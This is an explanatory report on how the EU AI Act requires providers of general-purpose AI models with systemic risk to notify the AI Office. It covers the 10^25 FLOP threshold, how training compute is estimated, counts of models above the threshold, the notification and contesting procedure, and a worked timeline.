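# First notifications of systemic-risk general-purpose AI models to the EU AI Office, 2025 to 2026

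## What the AI Act asks of the largest models, and from when

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI products and their uses, but one chapter covers the large models underlying those products. Since 2 August 2025, a company that develops one of the most advanced models has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Little is public about how companies have met this duty. In an explanation written ahead of August 2026, the Commission said that its AI Office had "received information" from providers since the previous year and had held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission named no company there, gave no count, and did not say how much of the information consisted of notifications.

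### The terms

The Act distinguishes models from systems, and the duty to notify applies to models. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the language model that produces its answers is a model.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with an indicative test. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language,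 images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the Act measures training by the total number of these steps. The European Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a large dataset. Because the test is only indicative, a model that meets it may still be too narrow to count, and some models below the threshold may be general enough to qualify.

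The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, a mirror of the legal text, it doesn't matter whether the provider charges for the model or has its head office outside the EU. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the Commission expects to be rare.

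Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. A provider that builds the model into its own product has also placed it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), relying on recital 97 of the Act, describes an exception for internal use that applies only if three conditions all hold: the company uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model is not classified as posing systemic risk. The last condition excludes the largest models, so a provider that builds one into its own system and puts that system into service cannot rely on the exception.

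The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The standard is therefore relative, and it rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model.

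### Two routes into the class

Article 51 provides two ways for a model to become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This compute threshold is a hundred times the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models.

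Meeting the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can try to rebut by arguing, with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no such risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model loses its systemic-risk classification and the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

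The rules are less clear for models below the threshold. Under the wording of Article 51(1)(a), a model that matches the best models in the world is in the class whatever its training compute, and its provider would have to notify. However, the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines call this route the "compute threshold condition" and treat smaller but capable models as candidates for the other route. A provider that stays under 10^25 FLOP and waits to hear from the Commission could cite that reading, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

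The second route, under Article 51(1)(b), is a Commission decision, usually called designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Act's enforcement. The Commission has to find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those under the first route, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In its answers on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in this assessment. The words "or an impact" also seem to let the Commission designate a model for its effect on the market even if it is less capable than the most advanced models.

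Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It would do so by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council (the body of member-state governments) can block. In May 2026 the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25.

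Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a test based on compute alone, whatever the threshold, may miss smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching models that use a lot of compute but that society hardly relies on. They also object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because ordinary models can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination too. In finance, where the concept of systemic risk matured, scholars look at how failures spread between institutions more than at the properties of any one institution.

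The Commission can consider more than compute when it designates a model, which partly answers the complaint about smaller systems. Hacker and colleagues reply that the Annex XIII criteria are still tied to a definition centred on the most advanced models. Their broader objection is to the law as written and does not change who has to notify under it. The critics also give little weight to a practical advantage of using compute for notification, which is that a company can estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to benchmark.

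### What membership brings

All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse. Article 52 requires the notification, which is due within two weeks. Providers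 that release a model as open source are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. National authorities share supervision under most of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Providers therefore notify only the Commission, rather than an authority in each of the 27 member states.

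Two documents from July 2025 explain how providers can interpret and meet their duties. The Commission's guidelines cover who has to comply. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Companies that want to avoid litigation therefore have good reason to follow them.

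Independent experts developed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states confirmed as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters are relevant to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other means and persuade the Commission that those means are adequate.

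The Commission promised that during the first year the AI Office would treat signatories of the Code who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. But according to recital 41 of the Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. By the summer of 2026 the Commission reported that most of the relevant providers had signed and were implementing the Code. This is weak evidence about notifications, because the duty to notify binds signatories and non-signatories alike, and a signature does not establish that a company has notified any particular model.

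### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines appear |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply, including the duty to notify |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers start to apply, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The transition period ends for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

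Article 113(b) brought the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models into application on 2 August 2025, but held back Article 101, which contains the fines for their providers, until August 2026. A company that failed to notify the AI Office of a new systemic-risk model during those twelve months was in breach of the Act, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

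In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply. Its best-known change delays the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

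That delay does not apply to general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. In Article 111 they replaced paragraph 2 and added a paragraph 4, but left paragraph 3, which sets the August 2027 date for older models. In Article 113 they left point (b), which sets the August 2025 date. Articles 88 to 94 and 101, on supervision and fines, are also unchanged. The consolidated law shows the same. The European Commission's *Article 52* has no flag on a site that flags every passage the Omnibus changed, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces Articles 111 and 113 with the dates for general-purpose models intact.

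Article 111(4) sets a new deadline of 2 December 2026 for marking synthetic audio, images, video and text under Article 50(2). It applies to certain providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026. Although Article 111(4) mentions "general-purpose AI systems", it does not affect the notification of models.

The Omnibus changed some related provisions. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. A new Article 64(3) calls for adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the budget procedure. The Office also gained exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. If a company sells a chatbot built on its own systemic-risk model, the Office will now generally supervise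 the chatbot as well as receive the model's notification.

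## How training compute is counted, and which models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Whether a company has to notify usually depends on its model's training compute, which the company calculates itself. The Act gives little guidance on how to do this. Recital 111 covers computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a very large dataset), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains more detailed rules.

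### What goes into the count

Providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly updates the model's parameters, at any stage of training.

| Compute spent on | Does the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
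| Training existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not required |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Not required |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not required |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not required |
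| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Not required |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. A provider that keeps such data private counts the compute used to generate it, including discarded samples. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. The provider does not count the compute used to train the generating model. The same applies to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

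The European Commission also counts training done after a model's release, because it treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of one lifecycle. It expects a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP to keep monitoring the total throughout that lifecycle. A model could therefore cross the threshold months after its release. A provider might dispute the inclusion of post-release training, since recital 111 refers only to computation "prior to deployment".

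The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the approaches that score well. Those attempts closely resemble private synthetic data, so a cautious provider would count the compute used for all of them, including the failures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that some newer training methods rely heavily on this kind of computation.

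The study's proposals would count less compute than the Commission's rules do. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave out synthetic data, because developers can easily reuse it between training runs and auditors can hardly trace it, though they acknowledged that recital 111 includes it. They also suggested that a model assembled from existing models should be assigned only the compute of its largest component, so ten combined models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP. The Commission includes the compute that trained the combined weights, which on a plain reading gives 10^26 FLOP.

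An estimate is acceptable if the provider documents its assumptions and, in its best judgement, the figure is accurate within 30%. The guidelines tie notification to the estimated value, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not seem to have to notify, even though the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25.

### Two ways to estimate it

Providers may use any method that meets this standard. The annex describes two, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

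The architecture-based method counts operations. For most large language models that use all their parameters for every token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), a simple approximation works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token and makes a prediction, takes about two. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

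Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The approximation ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed calculation for the same model and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

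Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the study recommends counting only active parameters. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 9 × 10^25 if all its parameters were active.

Under the distillation rule, a model can stay below the threshold however much it has learned from a parent model above it. Suppose a company has a parent model with a trillion active parameters, which took 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Generation needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the new ones, adds 4.2 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6.2 × 10^24, well below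 the threshold.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed that they actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

Take a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, the cluster performs:

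20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

The cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP after 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. According to Erben and colleagues, the largest training runs usually last two to four months, so a company with this cluster would cross the threshold early in a typical run. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, the size xAI's Memphis cluster reached in July 2024, would take less than three days.

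Lower numerical precision shortens this time further. The European Commission wants providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and chips typically perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. At the same utilisation, the 20,000 chips would need about a week with 8-bit operations.

Each method can be used to check the other. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and at an assumed 40% utilisation, reaching 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 68 days, which is plausible. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, and they generally favour the hardware-based one because it reveals less about a company's training methods. They also advise against excluding particular techniques from the count, because chip-usage records don't show how much compute each technique used. The Commission did exclude some techniques,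 and it let providers choose the estimation method. Requiring both estimates would mainly catch gross understatement, since they can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses.

### When a modified model has a new provider

The one-third limit for companies that modify someone else's model is hard to reach. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification alone would have to exceed the systemic-risk threshold. This helps explain why the European Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

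Often the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, because the developer keeps it secret. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models (a third of 10^23).

The fallback is stricter than the main rule for any model above the compute threshold, because a third of such a model's actual training compute is always more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model becomes a provider if the original model's training compute is undisclosed, but not if the model is Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is published.

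A company that passes the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. It made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. Because the addition is less than a third of the original, neither company would apparently have to notify the Commission. But the one-third criterion is only indicative, and the Commission could decide a particular case differently.

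### Which models are above the threshold

Outsiders began counting models above 10^25 FLOP when there was no official count. The most useful count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. It had passed 30 models by June 2025. In November 2026 the list had 33 entries, but the newest were from spring 2025. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

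To find candidates, Epoch AI reviewed benchmark leaderboards, releases from developers with enough hardware, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It then estimated each model's compute from public information.

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Cluster details, the previous model and benchmark scores |
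| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Likely scale compared with other models |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No figure | Performance and Google's computing resources |

Estimating compute from benchmark scores is the least direct of the defined methods. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. It then takes the median across benchmarks. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which would put it above the threshold, but the true figure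 was 7.9 × 10^24.

Estimates from other evidence can be just as imprecise. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels estimates "confident" if they are accurate within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten and "speculative" if within a factor of thirty. A model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used only 7 × 10^24. Such estimates are good evidence that a model is far above the threshold, but they can't establish whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

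Most closed models of 2026 have no training compute estimate, because their developers rarely publish the parameter counts, token counts or chip hours that either formula needs. Benchmark scores don't help much either. Epoch AI does not apply its benchmark method to reasoning models, because their performance depends partly on the compute they use to work through a problem at length before answering. The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because training methods keep improving.

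In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a record from 2025 should not have lasted well into 2026. Secrecy probably explains much of this, although developers may also have shifted spending away from ever-larger training runs.

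Grok 4's figure is fifty times the threshold, so the leading developers' flagship models of 2026 are unlikely to fall below it. Their smaller models are harder to judge. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably under 10^25 FLOP.

Published counts also differ because their compilers include different models. In April 2026, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, from the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, reported 12 "notable" models above the threshold and attributed the number to Epoch AI. Twelve days later, the same site's *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* put the count at more than 30. The site could not say whether new releases or a different way of counting had caused the increase. Companies are unlikely to have released more than 18 such models in under two weeks, so the two numbers probably came from different selections of Epoch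 AI's data.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows how much the count depends on which models are included. It covers only notable models, meaning those that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used or otherwise significant. It counts one model per new training run and drops those without a compute estimate, which reduced the 2023 total from 70 models to 44. The list of 33 has looser criteria. Eight of its entries have no compute figure and only nine are labelled "high-precision", so stricter criteria could easily cut it to about a dozen.

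These counts do not measure how many models companies have to notify. The list of 33 includes models regardless of their status on the EU market, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI added it. The entries predate August 2025, so the transition period covers those that had reached the EU market by then.

### Objections to compute as a measure

The European Commission uses compute thresholds but calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is an even weaker proxy for risk, because capabilities are themselves only an imperfect indicator of how dangerous a model is. The paper still supports compute thresholds as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny, and approves of the EU using them mainly in this way. It warns against using compute alone to decide whether a risk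 is acceptable.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the most suitable filter currently available because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it. Outside verification looks harder in practice, because many models have no reliable public compute estimate. The AI Office can request documents from a provider, but checking them against cloud companies' records would be harder. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other countries.

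A more serious worry is that training compute may predict capability less well than it used to. Developers now get large improvements from the later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The compute used in answering adds nothing to the training total. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened but see no sign that it has disappeared, and they cite the steady growth of training compute since 2018. That growth is weak evidence, because developers could keep using more training compute even as it became a poorer guide to what a model can do.

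*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, as posing systemic risk even though it took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission could do so only if ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Its indicative test for that applies to models that generate language, images or video, and its guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks.

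CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to numerical thresholds on principle. It argues that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the Act's original definition of AI systems, which was technologically neutral and took account of their context. The Commission defends the thresholds on practical grounds, because many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them and need a test that is simple to check.

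*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as the measure for now because providers have to track it anyway and dataset size is a worse guide. It asks for an optional capability test as an alternative, but concedes that benchmarks offer little legal certainty because models quickly reach the top scores and new benchmarks keep replacing old ones.

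### Whether the threshold should rise

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission published their study in October 2025, one of six from a pool of outside experts, who had worked closely with the AI Office. The Commission has not adopted the recommendation as its position.

The paper argues that compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It considers 10^25 FLOP too low a threshold because it covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and the AI Office has limited capacity to examine them. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on the Epoch AI list, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 would have exceeded a threshold of 10^26, so all of Mistral's models would have dropped out.

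A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have brought only brief relief. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will grow tenfold in under a year and a half.

Erben and colleagues therefore want a review twice a year. They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, for instance at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But such a rule would depend on what companies disclose, and Erben and colleagues warn that companies could time their disclosures to influence it.

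Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead, because developers need less compute for the same capability and more capable models can stay below a fixed limit. The study would leave most of these models to designation, because a lower threshold would also bring in many outdated ones. That is a sensible way to save the AI Office work, but the Office would then have to find capable smaller models without compute-based notifications.

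The European Commission's review of the threshold had produced no change by 27 July 2026. A later change is possible, but the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act changing the threshold. An act adopted after 27 July would therefore normally take effect in late October at the earliest, leaving little time for it to change who must notify before December.

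## What a notification is and when it is due

A notification is a short statement to the European Commission that a model has met, or will meet, the condition for the systemic-risk class. In practice, the condition is the compute threshold. Under Article 52(1), in the Commission's published text, the provider must notify "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

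### When the two weeks start

The duty to notify can arise before training ends. According to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training a large model takes a lot of planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can already know that a model will pass the threshold.

The European Commission goes further in its guidelines and wants providers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, since the planning happens before then. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP then has two weeks to notify. A provider with a lower estimate must notify if its monitoring later shows that the model will pass the threshold.

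Suppose a company plans to train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides halfway through to add a round of reinforcement learning that will take another 2 × 10^24. The two weeks start with that decision, because the company now knows the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25. It can't wait until the running total passes the threshold.

The Commission's standard is also somewhat broader than the wording of the Act. Article 52(1) refers to knowledge that the model will meet the condition, whereas the guidelines call for notification if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. A company that has planned a run above the threshold but secured only part of the funding might have to notify under the guidelines. It could reply that it doesn't yet know whether the run will go ahead at that size.

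The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the rule as requiring providers to notify before training if they can reasonably foresee passing the threshold. This is slightly stricter than the guidelines, which seem to let a company that finishes its estimate just before training starts notify up to two weeks into the run.

The first notifications were due by 16 August 2025. The European Commission expected them from every provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August. It asked companies that expected difficulties with their new duties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for companies that had not yet placed a systemic-risk model on the market.

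### What the provider sends, and how

A notification has to include the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the European Commission asks for two things in particular:

- the estimated training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information

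This list is short, though not exhaustive. It doesn't include a risk assessment, benchmark results or a release date, and a provider that notifies before training could hardly supply final versions of these. The AI Office receives some of this information separately. For example, companies that follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice send it a framework for managing risks and a report on each model.

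According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page accompanying the guidelines, providers must submit their documents through EU SEND, a platform meant to keep them confidential and authentic. A provider can submit them itself or through its authorised representative, the agent in the EU that a provider from outside the EU normally has to appoint. Providers also use EU SEND to submit serious-incident reports, the documents required by the Code, and, if they haven't signed the Code, explanations of how they comply.

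The European Commission also gives providers a dedicated email address for notifications and says that the AI Office has practical guidance available. There does not seem to be a public template for notifications, though the Commission has published one for reporting serious incidents, as the news service MLex reported in *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

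### Notification is not approval

The Act does not require a provider to wait for a reply before releasing a model. Article 52 sets no waiting period, requires no licence, and does not require the Commission to confirm that it agrees with a notification. Under that article, a provider that has notified on time can release its model the day after notifying.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a conformity assessment before placing those systems on the market, according to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions. The rules for general-purpose models include no equivalent step.

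Early notification gives the AI Office time to ask questions. If a provider notifies before a three-month training run, the Office learns about the model at least three months before it reaches the market. The European Commission encourages providers to cooperate informally with the Office during training, partly so that they can release their models on time. Providers have a reason to cooperate, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require risk mitigation or a recall. But a provider that hears nothing back from the Office may go ahead.

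### Contesting the classification

A provider that contests the classification under Article 52(2) presents its arguments with the notification. If the notification is due before training, the provider has to argue about the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

The European Commission therefore accepts forecasts, for instance from scaling analyses, which use the results of smaller training runs to predict those of a larger one. It says it may also consider new information that the provider submits after the notification.

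The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider has to show that it will not match the most advanced models at the time of notification, and should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to send anything else that bears on capabilities:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the company selects and processes them
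- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output, and expected tool use
- the context length, which is how much text the model can take into account at once

The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider with a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case in 2026, when the largest known training run is many times larger, than when 10^25 was close to the frontier.

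This makes the procedure a partial substitute for raising the threshold, but not a very convenient one, because each provider has to argue its case for each model and hand over design details that an ordinary notification doesn't require. Some companies may prefer to accept the classification, especially if they already follow the Safety and Security chapter for their other models.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues lend this argument some support by reading the Act as making high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient for the systemic-risk class. The Act's definition of systemic risk has further elements, such as a significant impact on the EU market, and on this reading a provider could try to show that one of them is missing.

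The European Commission allows this argument in its guidelines but gives no example of a model for which it would succeed. It also writes there that high-impact capabilities "determine" whether a model is in the class, which suggests that it expects few exceptions.

The Commission also does not accept safety measures as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class, though companies might find this the most natural argument. Suppose a model can give useful help with building a biological weapon, but its developer has trained it to refuse and added a filter. In the Commission's view, the model still presents the risk, and the developer has to keep checking that the refusals and the filter work. These safeguards count towards the duty to mitigate systemic risks. To take the model out of the class, the Commission's answers say, the provider would have to show that it poses no systemic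 risk even without them.

The line between a safeguard and a characteristic of the model may not always be clear. A provider that removes all advanced biology from the training data has taken a safety measure, but its model may also be bad at biology. The Commission lists data selection among the information that bears on capabilities, so the provider could reasonably present it as evidence. The provider would still have to show that the model is not among the most advanced in general, or that its remaining capabilities pose no systemic risk.

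#### What happens while the Commission decides, and afterwards

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the provider learns that its challenge has been accepted.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the European Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider can also see its file, subject to confidentiality, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the provider can't know how long it will have to keep complying while it waits.

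After an acceptance, the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the information behind the decision was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

It is less clear whether a provider can seek reassessment after a rejection. Under Article 52(5), providers can request one after six months, but only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). A provider whose challenge is rejected has no such right in the text, even though its model will look less advanced every year. The Commission partly fills this gap by stating that its decision may set out conditions for a future reassessment.

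No provider's attempt to contest a systemic-risk classification seems to be public. The Commission's guidelines and answers describe the procedure without mentioning a case. This is only weak evidence that no company has tried, since Article 52 doesn't require the provider or the Commission to publish the arguments or the decision.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The company plans a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which will take 81 days, and wants to sell the model in the EU. It expects the model to be well behind the leading ones.

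| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company completes its estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks start |
| 10 March | It notifies the Commission through EU SEND, explains its estimate and contests the classification, using forecast benchmark scores |
| 16 March | The two weeks end, and pre-training starts |
| 13 May | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP, and the duties for systemic-risk models start |
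| 5 June | Training ends |
| 15 June | The company sends the Commission actual benchmark results |
| 22 June | It releases the model in the EU without waiting for the decision |
| 20 July | The Commission informs the company of its decision |

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company's extra duties end on 20 July, after 68 days. If it rejects them, the duties continue, and the company would have seen a draft of the decision before that date. The Commission could decide in July, before its enforcement powers started in August 2026, because its power to take decisions under Article 52 started in August 2025.

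The example follows the Commission's reading. A company that started counting only when its model passed the threshold on 13 May would think it had until 27 May to notify, but under that reading it would already be more than two months late by then.

### Can the duty arise before release?

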